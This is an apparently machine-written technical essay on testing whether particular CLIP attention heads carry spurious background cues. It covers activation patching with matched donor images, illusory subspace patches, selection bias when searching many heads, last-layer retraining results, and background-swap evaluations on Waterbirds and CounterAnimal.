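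An experimenter can estimate this effect by inserting random vectors that differ from the original output by as much as the lake donor's output does. If labels change as often with the random vectors as with the donor's output, the changes are probably due to the disturbance. Patching landbirds as well as waterbirds, as in the paired design, also helps to detect this disturbance.

### What else the donor carries

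If the donor image has a different bird as well as a different background, the patch carries over the head's response to both. Suppose an image of a cormorant in a forest has a margin of −0.5, and the head under test adds −0.4 to the margin for a forest, −0.1 for a lake, +0.7 for a heron and nothing for a cormorant.

| Donor image | Shift in margin | New margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron on a lake | +1.0 | +0.5 | waterbird |
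| Heron in a forest | +0.7 | +0.2 | waterbird |
| The same cormorant on a lake | +0.3 | −0.2 | landbird |
| The same cormorant and forest, slightly brighter | 0 | −0.5 | landbird |

Patching from the heron in the forest changes the label even though that photograph has the same cue as the original, so changing the bird must be enough to cause the flip. Patching from the cormorant on the lake, which changes only the background, moves the margin but not past zero. An experimenter who used only the heron on the lake, where both the bird and the background differ, would wrongly credit the flip to the lake. The brighter photograph differs from the original only in something irrelevant, so repeating that patch across many images would show how often labels change when the donor and recipient don't differ meaningfully.

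The clearest evidence that the donor determines which heads an experiment finds again comes from language models. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the repeated name, they missed most of the three heads that copy the answer. When they changed the first mention of each name instead, almost every technique they tried found all three. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden, each asking which country the person leads. This finds components that distinguish the two people, but it can't find components that respond only to the fact that the answer is a country, because that is true of both prompts.

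*How Vision Transformers Represent Position* applies donor controls to images, comparing four sources of donor activations: the original image, a different image with matching positions, the original image with shuffled positions, and the dataset average. If a different image works as well as the original when the positions match, and the original fails when its positions are shuffled, the activations must be restoring position rather than the picture's content, which is what the researchers conclude. A test of a background head would instead vary the scenery while keeping the bird and its position fixed.

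A difference in the bird's position between the two images can also be a confound. A head writes a vector to every token, so if the bird is on the left of the donor image and on the right of the recipient, patching all tokens puts the head's output for the donor's bird on tokens that show trees in the recipient. Patching only the class token avoids this mismatch, but leaves out whatever the head passes to later layers through the other tokens.

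When paired photographs aren't available, the experimenter can use many donors, balanced so that the lake and forest groups have the same mix of species, sizes and positions. The difference between the groups' flip rates then estimates the effect of the background, but a flip from any single donor remains ambiguous.

### Heads with several roles and patches along one direction

Even a perfect donor replaces everything that differs between the head's two outputs, and ablating a head with mixed responses, such as one for both trees and brown plumage, removes all of them. An obvious remedy is to replace only the part of the output that concerns the background. Let $a$ be the head's output on the image, $a'$ its output on the donor, and $v$ a vector of length one that points in the direction associated with the background. The patched output is

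$$a_{\text{new}}=a+\big(\langle a',v\rangle-\langle a,v\rangle\big)\,v$$

Patching only along $v$ leaves the parts of the activation orthogonal to $v$ unchanged, but finding the right $v$ is difficult. A search for the direction that changes the label most reliably can return one that the network does not normally use.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that has three hidden units. For an input $x$, the units take the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $0\cdot h_1+2h_2+1\cdot h_3$, which equals $x$. Let the output stand for the margin, with $x=-1$ for a forest and $x=+1$ for a lake. The signal reaches the output through $h_3$. The first unit also differs between forest and lake, but it doesn't affect the output because its output weight is zero. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is zero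 for every input.

The table shows what happens when we patch from the lake run into the forest run, which starts at $(-1,0,-1)$ with a margin of −1.

| What the patch replaces | Hidden units afterwards | Margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_3$ | (−1, 0, 1) | +1 | waterbird |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$, both in full | (1, 0, −1) | −1 | landbird |
| Only the diagonal direction between $h_1$ and $h_2$ | (0, 1, −1) | +1 | waterbird |

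In the last row, $v=(1/\sqrt2,\,1/\sqrt2,\,0)$. The lake and forest runs differ along this direction only because of $h_1$, but the patch adds the difference equally to $h_1$ and $h_2$. This sets $h_2$ to 1, a value that no input produces, and changes the output exactly as replacing $h_3$ would. Replacing both $h_1$ and $h_2$ in full has no effect, so the patch along $v$ flips the label through a path that is normally inactive.

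Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, using sentences where the model has to give the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little to this task. They used gradient descent to find the direction in that MLP whose replacement best made the model behave as if the names' order had changed. They then removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore. For comparison, they did much the same with the residual stream after layer 8, this time removing the part that the answer-copying heads don't read. The middle column shows how much the right name's lead over the wrong one fell, where 100% means the average lead is gone.

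| Patch | Fall in the lead | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Best direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the component that can't influence the output eliminates most of the MLP direction's effect but almost none of the residual-stream direction's. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so finding one doesn't depend on anything the MLP learned. In the larger GPT-2 XL, patching along directions of this kind changed the model's answers to factual questions, while patching the whole MLP had a negligible effect.

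These experiments were on MLPs in language models, but a head in CLIP could behave the same way. The head's direct effect on the margin depends on only one direction in its output. Suppose its outputs for lakes and forests differ only at right angles to that direction. Replacing the whole output then leaves the margin unchanged, but patching along a direction that combines the lake-forest difference with the margin direction can flip the label. Patching the whole head is therefore a useful check on any narrower patch. If only the narrower patch flips the label, the experimenter should check whether the head's output normally varies along the direction that affects the margin.

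### The reply from Wu and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). Some of them had developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues used. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later weights map to zero, so almost any direction that describes the data will have a component in those directions. They think the diagonal patch reveals a fact about the network's geometry.

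They show that the test is too broad by applying it to $h_3$, which it also classes as illusory even though $h_3$ does pass on the signal. The output weights also map part of the $h_3$ direction to zero. Removing that part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching with this shortened vector retains only 20% of the effect. With the numbers above, the margin would move from −1 to −0.6 and the label would stay "landbird".

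The diagonal direction retains 40% in the same calculation, so the correct direction scores worse on the test. But this result depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. Makelov and colleagues describe patching along the line that the vector spans, which means scaling it back to length one, and both directions then recover the full effect. The example shows that this test can't separate the two directions in a network with a single output, but that is weak evidence against using it on an MLP with hundreds of outputs.

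Their objections to the experiments are stronger. In GPT-2 Small, the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the answers, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that a patch lowering the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves its lead without changing the answer. In their paper, Makelov and colleagues reply to this kind of objection by noting that several components usually contribute to an answer, so three with an effect of this size would be enough to change it. Someone counting flips would rarely be misled by this direction, but could be misled by the ones for factual questions.

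Wu and colleagues also criticise Makelov and colleagues for training each of those factual directions on a single pair of facts. A direction fitted to make one prompt produce another prompt's answer may do nothing else, so Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones. This criticism doesn't apply to the experiment with names, which used new names and sentence templates for testing.

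The two sides disagree partly because they want to explain different things. The diagonal patch correctly shows what the network could do with an altered activation. But explaining why CLIP labelled this mallard a landbird requires knowing the route the signal took in the original run. Makelov and colleagues' caution is justified there, whatever we call the phenomenon, because patching a direction can change the label even if that direction played no part in producing the original one.

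Narrower patches can also miss information spread across several heads. When Wu and colleagues looked for name order in the heads of layer 8, no direction in a single head changed any answers as intended. The two most important heads together changed less than 20% of answers as intended, compared with about 48% for the layer's combined attention output.

### Searching through many heads

If each of 144 heads independently had a 2% chance of flipping a given image, the chance that at least one did would be

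$$1-0.98^{144}\approx 0.95$$

On average, about three of the 144 heads would each flip the classification when patched. An experimenter who tried every head and reported one that worked could nearly always produce an example, even if no head had a special connection with the background. Trying zeros, an average and ten donors as replacements for each head would raise the number of attempts from 144 to 1,728.

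Real heads are not independent, so the chance of finding a flip may be much lower than 95%. Suppose 10% of images are close to a tie, and each head flips 20% of those and none of the others. Each head still flips 2% of all images, but a search finds a flip in only about 10% of images, and nearly always finds several for each of those. Heads also differ in importance. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* describes a 2019 study by Michel and colleagues that removed each of the 144 heads of BERT, a language model, and found that most contributed very little. The 95% figure is useful as a warning, but it isn't an estimate for any actual model.

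Averaging over images doesn't remove the problem. Suppose each head flips 2% of images and we test all of them on 200 images. A typical head flips four, but the best of the 144 will usually flip about ten by luck. That head appears to flip 5% of images, but it would flip only about 2% of new ones. A cutoff of two standard deviations doesn't solve this by itself either. If the effects of 144 heads follow a normal distribution, six or seven will lie beyond the cutoff whether or not any head is special. All of the heads that Zhang and Nanda detected this way belonged to a circuit already known from other work, which is better evidence for them than passing the cutoff.

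*Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* searched 144 heads of a Chinese-language CLIP by suppressing them one at a time. To suppress a head, the researchers cut its attention to the image patches by 90% and rescaled the weights, so most of the attention moved to the class token. The intact model's mean recall, which measures how often it finds the right picture for a caption, was 79.9% on the validation set. The most helpful single suppression raised it to 81.1%, and the next four each raised it to between 80.7% and 80.8%.

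The researchers had not identified any spurious cue. They suggest that harmful heads may carry such cues or have fitted noise in the training data, but the search selects heads whose removal raises recall, whatever the reason. An improvement after removing a head is therefore weak evidence that the head was responding to a background.

They picked these heads using the same validation set they used to measure the gain. Suppressing all the individually harmful heads together raised recall on that set by 2.6 points, from 79.9% to 82.5%. On the test set, which played no part in the choice, recall rose by 1.5 points, from 81.1% to 82.6%. Some of the difference may come from the test set's higher starting point, but one would also expect a smaller gain on new images after a search. More than half of the improvement remained, so suppressing these heads does help on images that weren't used to choose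 them.

The same precaution works for flips. An experimenter can divide the birds into two sets, keeping both versions of each bird in the same set, then choose the head on one set and count flips on the other. To make a claim about one mallard, the experimenter should choose the head using other birds and then patch it once on the mallard. If the search has already included the mallard, the experimenter can make a fairer comparison by repeating the whole search with donors that share the mallard's forest background and counting how often the best head flips a label.

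The test images should also resemble the ones the claim is about. In a later experiment, the researchers chose heads in an English-language CLIP using 1,000 captioned photographs, then tested the edited model on a different benchmark. The edit raised the share of captions for which the model ranked the right picture first from 74.8% to 77.4% for natural photographs, but lowered it from 17.1% to 14.6% for other kinds of picture.

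## Whether the changed prediction rests on the object

Even with a well-matched donor and a head chosen on other birds, a corrected label may not depend on the bird, as with the heron in a forest. The new label may come mainly from the bird, from another spurious cue, or from a bias toward "waterbird" that is the same for every photograph. Editing the photograph while the patch is in place can distinguish these cases.

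### Editing the image after the patch

Suppose an image of a pelican in a forest has a margin of +0.4 after the experimenter mean-ablates the background head. The table shows three possible breakdowns of that margin, and how the margin would change in each case if the experimenter removed the bird or replaced the scenery with plain grey. The constant includes the head's average output. The experimenter keeps the head's output fixed throughout, because each edit would otherwise change it too.

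| Main source of the label | Bird | Other scenery | Constant | Margin without the bird | Margin without the scenery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bird | +0.6 | −0.3 | +0.1 | −0.2 (landbird) | +0.7 (waterbird) |
| A second cue | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.3 (waterbird) | −0.1 (landbird) |
| A default | 0 | −0.1 | +0.5 | +0.4 (waterbird) | +0.5 (waterbird) |

If the label depends on the bird, it changes when the bird is removed and stays the same when the scenery is removed. If it depends on a second cue, it stays the same without the bird but changes without the scenery. If it is the model's default label, neither edit changes it.

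Swapping the pelican for a sparrow is a weaker test than removing it. If the sparrow contributes −0.6, the margin becomes negative in all three cases, including the one where the pelican contributed nothing. The swap shows that the patched model can respond to a bird, but not that the pelican produced this label.

CLIP could realistically rely on a second cue. *From What to How* (2025) found over 220 failure cases across several CLIP models, including spurious visual correlations, text in the picture and ambiguous class names such as "crane". A photograph of a pelican could contain both a forest and a watermark, and replacing the forest head's output would leave the watermark's influence in place.

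If the bird is covered with a grey rectangle, the model can respond to the rectangle. Vision transformers allow a better method, which is to leave the bird's patches out of the sequence. *Detecting Regional Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers via Token Discarding* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) gives examples where a convolutional network mislabels a partly masked picture (a corgi becomes a doormat), while a vision transformer without the masked patches still labels it correctly. The gap in the sequence could still reveal the bird's outline, so leaving out a whole rectangle around the bird would be safer.

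### Evidence that the object information was already there

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) provides the main reason to expect that a corrected label often rests on the object. A ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds in the ordinary way had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%, but the same network reached 93.7% on the birds alone, against plain grey. A network whose training set contained no birds on the "wrong" background improved from 38.4% to 94% in the same comparison. Without backgrounds, the only groups are the two kinds of bird, so a default towards one class can't explain these results.

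They then replaced the network's last layer with a new one, fitted on validation images with equal numbers from each combination of bird and background, and left the rest of the network unchanged. In the main benchmark runs, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. The features that the last layer receives must therefore have already contained the information needed to classify the birds.

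The grey-background test is closer to patching than retraining is because it keeps the original last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's score for a full picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This supports the simple addition in the table above, but only for a convolutional network trained on Waterbirds.

Some of the information a new last layer recovers may be general-purpose. In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues used pictures with a handwritten digit in the top half and an object that is harder to classify, such as a coat or a car, in the bottom half. A new last layer on a network trained only on the digits still distinguished coats from dresses with 92.1% accuracy, but cars from trucks with only 61.4%. Networks trained on the full pictures did better unless the digit always matched the label, in which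 case they did about as well as the digit-only network on both tasks.

Other work describes when ordinary training learns the core feature well. *Freeze then Train* (2022) analyses a two-layer linear network and concludes that a retrained last layer is guaranteed to work only if the core feature is less noisy than the spurious one. *Complexity Matters* (2024) finds that easy spurious features slow down the learning of core features, and that networks keep the spurious features even after learning the core ones. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) finds that, on natural datasets, models with higher ordinary accuracy also have higher worst-group accuracy after retraining.

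### What later work changed

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found, in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, that retraining the last layer doesn't improve on the original model when the held-out set has the same group balance as the training set. Other researchers had reported gains with held-out data that they thought was equally imbalanced, but the paper traces most of the gain to better group balance in that data. So the 92.9% measures what a last layer can extract from the features when its training data includes enough birds on mismatched backgrounds. The original last layer may have given that information little weight.

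Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, repeated the procedure on Waterbirds and on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in their collection had a coloured patch stuck to the skin nearby, but none of the malignant ones did. They created the missing group by pasting patches onto malignant images in the validation and test sets. The table gives accuracy in percent.

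| Skin images | Original | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, with patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, with pasted patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Le and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8% for the group that started out worst. But after retraining, the model did worst on a different group, benign lesions without a patch, so worst-group accuracy in the usual sense rose only to 77.7%.

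If the retrained model didn't use the patches, its accuracy should be about the same with and without them, but it is much higher with them in both classes. The new last layer may have learned to tell real patches from pasted ones, and to treat real ones as a sign of a benign lesion and pasted ones as a sign of a malignant one. Le and colleagues don't test this, but they did find neurons that respond to the lesion when there is no patch and switch to the patch when there is one, and the retrained layer still used some of these.

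All this makes it plausible that patching out a background head would make the label depend on the bird. But retraining chooses a new direction in which to read the features, while a patch leaves CLIP's class texts unchanged, so information about the mallard helps only if it has a component along the existing direction $w$. The retraining results are also averages over many birds. Even with a last layer fitted to balanced data, about 7% of the worst group is still misclassified, and this mallard could be in that 7%.

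For a single photograph, the experimenter can run the unpatched model on the cut-out mallard against a grey background. If the margin is clearly positive, the bird alone is enough for the model to predict "waterbird" with the existing class texts. A stronger test uses many birds and compares each one's margin on grey with its margin in the forest after the patch. If the patched labels depend on the birds, the two margins should be positively correlated across birds.

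### Removing background heads on natural photographs

Unlike Waterbirds, the CounterAnimal benchmark uses natural photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the iNaturalist app. According to *SwordBench* (2026), one part shows animals in their typical habitat and the other against uncommon backgrounds, such as polar bears on grass. People usually call these the easy and hard sets.

In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo and colleagues tested CLIP on the hard set after removing the hand-labelled background heads, and again after applying Locate-Then-Correct with the spurious heads that method had found on Waterbirds. The table gives accuracy in percent.

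| Edit | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 66.1 | 72.7 |
| Remove hand-labelled heads | 52.6 | 62.5 | 71.4 |
| Locate-Then-Correct | 55.2 | 66.3 | 73.8 |

Removing the hand-labelled heads lowered accuracy in all three models, although the background should be most misleading in these photographs. ViT-L lost the most accuracy, whereas the same kind of edit had raised its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 17.3 points in Yeo and colleagues' own test.

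Locate-Then-Correct raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.1 points. The hard set has 5,926 photographs, so the gain on ViT-L is a net increase of about 12 correct classifications. If the edit changed whether CLIP was right on 150 photographs, a net change of 12 in either direction could easily happen by chance. The method also strengthens class heads, so the ablation may have contributed little even to the larger gain on ViT-H.

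We also can't tell whether the edits made CLIP less dependent on the background. Yeo and colleagues list the gap between easy and hard accuracy for each edit, but adding the gap to the hard accuracy gives the same easy accuracy for every edit of a given model (75.9%, 81.9% and 87.4% for the three models), so they apparently measured every gap from the intact model's easy accuracy. If removing the hand-labelled heads lowered easy accuracy more than hard accuracy, the background's influence would have shrunk even though hard accuracy fell.

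The hard set may also be a poor test of background reliance. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) point out in *Concept Regions Matter* that its creators used CLIP's accuracy to divide the photographs into easy and hard, so the two sets also differ in other ways, such as the poses of the flamingos. CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but Agarwal and colleagues attributed only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors to the background. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

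They don't say that these are percentages of errors, but the 60.4% they give for confusions between similar classes can't be a share of all photographs. If they are percentages of errors, background errors make up about 3.4% of the hard set, so removing the background's influence could not raise accuracy by much more than that. If the removed heads also help to distinguish similar animals, removing them could easily lower accuracy overall.

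That 3.4% is probably too low because of how Agarwal and colleagues assign causes to errors. They group similar patches, block all attention to one group at a time, and measure how far the picture's similarity to the predicted class falls. They count an error as background-driven if the resulting map overlaps mostly with the background. But the label depends on the difference between two classes' scores. A jaguar's spots make up most of its similarity to both "cheetah" and "jaguar", so their effects may nearly cancel, and some dry grass could then change the label to "cheetah" even though the map would still highlight the cat.

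### When the background is good evidence

Some of the accuracy lost on CounterAnimal may have been legitimate. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) shows a dog that is nearly impossible to identify when the background, including its owners, is suppressed. A spectacled bear with partly hidden facial markings also becomes difficult to identify without the background. In a third photograph, taken after a rare snowfall in South Africa, the background suggests a snow leopard, but the animal is a cheetah.

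*How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) measures how much the background contributes. Across 35 models, replacing the natural background with a neutral one lowered accuracy by roughly 12 to 16 percentage points. Six representative models identified the exact class from the background alone 13.3% of the time on average.

A model can mislabel the mallard even when it gives the background the right weight. Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, and a forest is four times as likely behind a landbird as behind a waterbird. If the bird's appearance makes "waterbird" three times as likely as "landbird", the combined odds of waterbird to landbird are 3 to 4 (assuming the two kinds of evidence are independent within each class), so the best guess is "landbird". Removing the forest's contribution corrects the label for this mallard, but it would make the model wrong more often across all photographs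 of this kind.

Whether a corrected label is an improvement depends on where the model will be used. Ignoring the background doesn't reduce accuracy on the balanced Waterbirds test set, but it could in ordinary photographs, where the background is usually a good clue to the kind of bird.

### Changing the background instead of the head

Changing the image's background measures the background's full effect on the label, through all heads. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested OpenAI's CLIP on the same birds over different backgrounds. CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land. For landbirds, its accuracy was 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. The intact ViT-L in Gandelsman and colleagues' experiment correctly classified only 47.7% of landbirds on water, so an experimenter should measure the background's effect in the setup that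 will be patched.

Swaps and similar edits have their own side effects. Agarwal and colleagues took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image generator to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. ViT-B/16's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, with hardly any change for some classes and drops of more than 50 points for others. The generator may have caused part of the fall by altering the object. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) adds random noise to the spurious region instead. Adding noise to the background of loggerhead turtle images reduced CLIP ViT-B/32's accuracy from 84.6% to 30.8%, but the noise may also disturb the model in ways unrelated to losing the background.

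Researchers also use background swaps to retrain models. The method in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) makes new training images by cutting out the foreground and pasting it onto filled-in backgrounds. If the mallard's label changes after such training, the new label comes from new weights, so the change is weak evidence of which head was responsible in the original model.

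### Checking which patches matter

Kang and colleagues' token-discarding method checks whether a prediction depends on patches inside the object's bounding box. It leaves out each of the picture's 196 patches in turn and records the change $z_i$ in the model's confidence in the correct class. Two ratios then compare the patches outside the box with those inside:

$$\text{A-TSI}=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{i\in\text{outside}}\,z_i}{\operatorname{mean}_{i\in\text{inside}}\,z_i},\qquad \text{M-TSI}=\frac{\max_{i\in\text{outside}}\,z_i}{\max_{i\in\text{inside}}\,z_i}$$

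An M-TSI above 1 means the patches outside the box matter more than those inside. Kang and colleagues compared three vision transformers with the same architecture on 26,317 ImageNet photographs that all three classified correctly. M-TSI averaged 0.64 for the model trained on labels, and 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE, which were both first trained without labels. Training therefore affects how much a model relies on patches outside the box, even when the predicted label is the same.

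A high M-TSI doesn't always indicate a spurious cue. The classes with the highest values were the space bar, the ice-hockey puck and the ping-pong ball, and Kang and colleagues note that small objects like these may fill only one patch. Some boxes were also wrong, for example covering only a few plants in a field full of rapeseed.

Low A-TSI values can also be misleading, because the method removes one patch at a time. Suppose a bird covers 40 patches that each add 0.01 to the model's confidence, and the forest covers 156 that each add 0.002. A-TSI is then 0.2, which suggests the model relies little on the forest, but the forest adds 0.31 in total, compared with 0.40 for the bird. The method works better for watermarks, which cover a few patches, than for forests.

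Someone could apply the method to the mallard after a corrective patch to see whether the influential image patches now lie on the bird. The 2025 paper defines $z_i$ as the absolute change in confidence, while the peer-reviewed version, *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2026), keeps the sign. If the forest still lowers the model's confidence in "waterbird" after the corrective patch, leaving out a forest image patch raises that confidence. The absolute version would count this rise as reliance on the forest, even though the model predicts "waterbird" despite the forest.

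Attention maps are not a reliable substitute for discarding patches in this check. Ratios computed by the two methods correlated strongly in DINO but only weakly in the model trained on labels.

### Both kinds of test on one model

Few studies change both the image and the model's internals. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) pasted ImageNet objects onto other backgrounds and tested a model with and without a mask on its attention. The unmasked model scored 57.2% and labelled a jay on a beach as a sea lion, while the masked model labelled the jay correctly. In this example, the background swap and the mask both suggest that the beach caused the error. But the mask covers regions of the image and doesn't isolate an attention head.

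The best comparison for heads comes from Hufe and colleagues' work on text added to photographs. On ViT-L, the text lowered accuracy by 27.9 points. Removing the typographic heads recovered 20.3 of those points, and blurring the text in the picture recovered 23.2. Together, these gains exceed the loss by 15.6 points. If the text only caused errors, and both remedies corrected only those errors, then they corrected the same pictures for at least 15.6 points, or about three quarters of the gain from removing the heads. Hufe and colleagues don't report the actual overlap.

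Nobody seems to have published an image-by-image comparison for background heads, but it would need only four runs per bird. The bird is shown on a lake and in a forest, and each image is run once with the head intact and once with the head's output fixed at its average. Suppose the mallard's margin is +2.0 on the lake and −0.2 in the forest with the head intact, and +1.0 and +0.8 with its output fixed. The background's effect has fallen from 2.2 to 0.2, so most of it passed through this head. If the margins with the output fixed were +3.0 and +0.8 instead, the label in the forest would still change, but the background's effect would remain 2.2.
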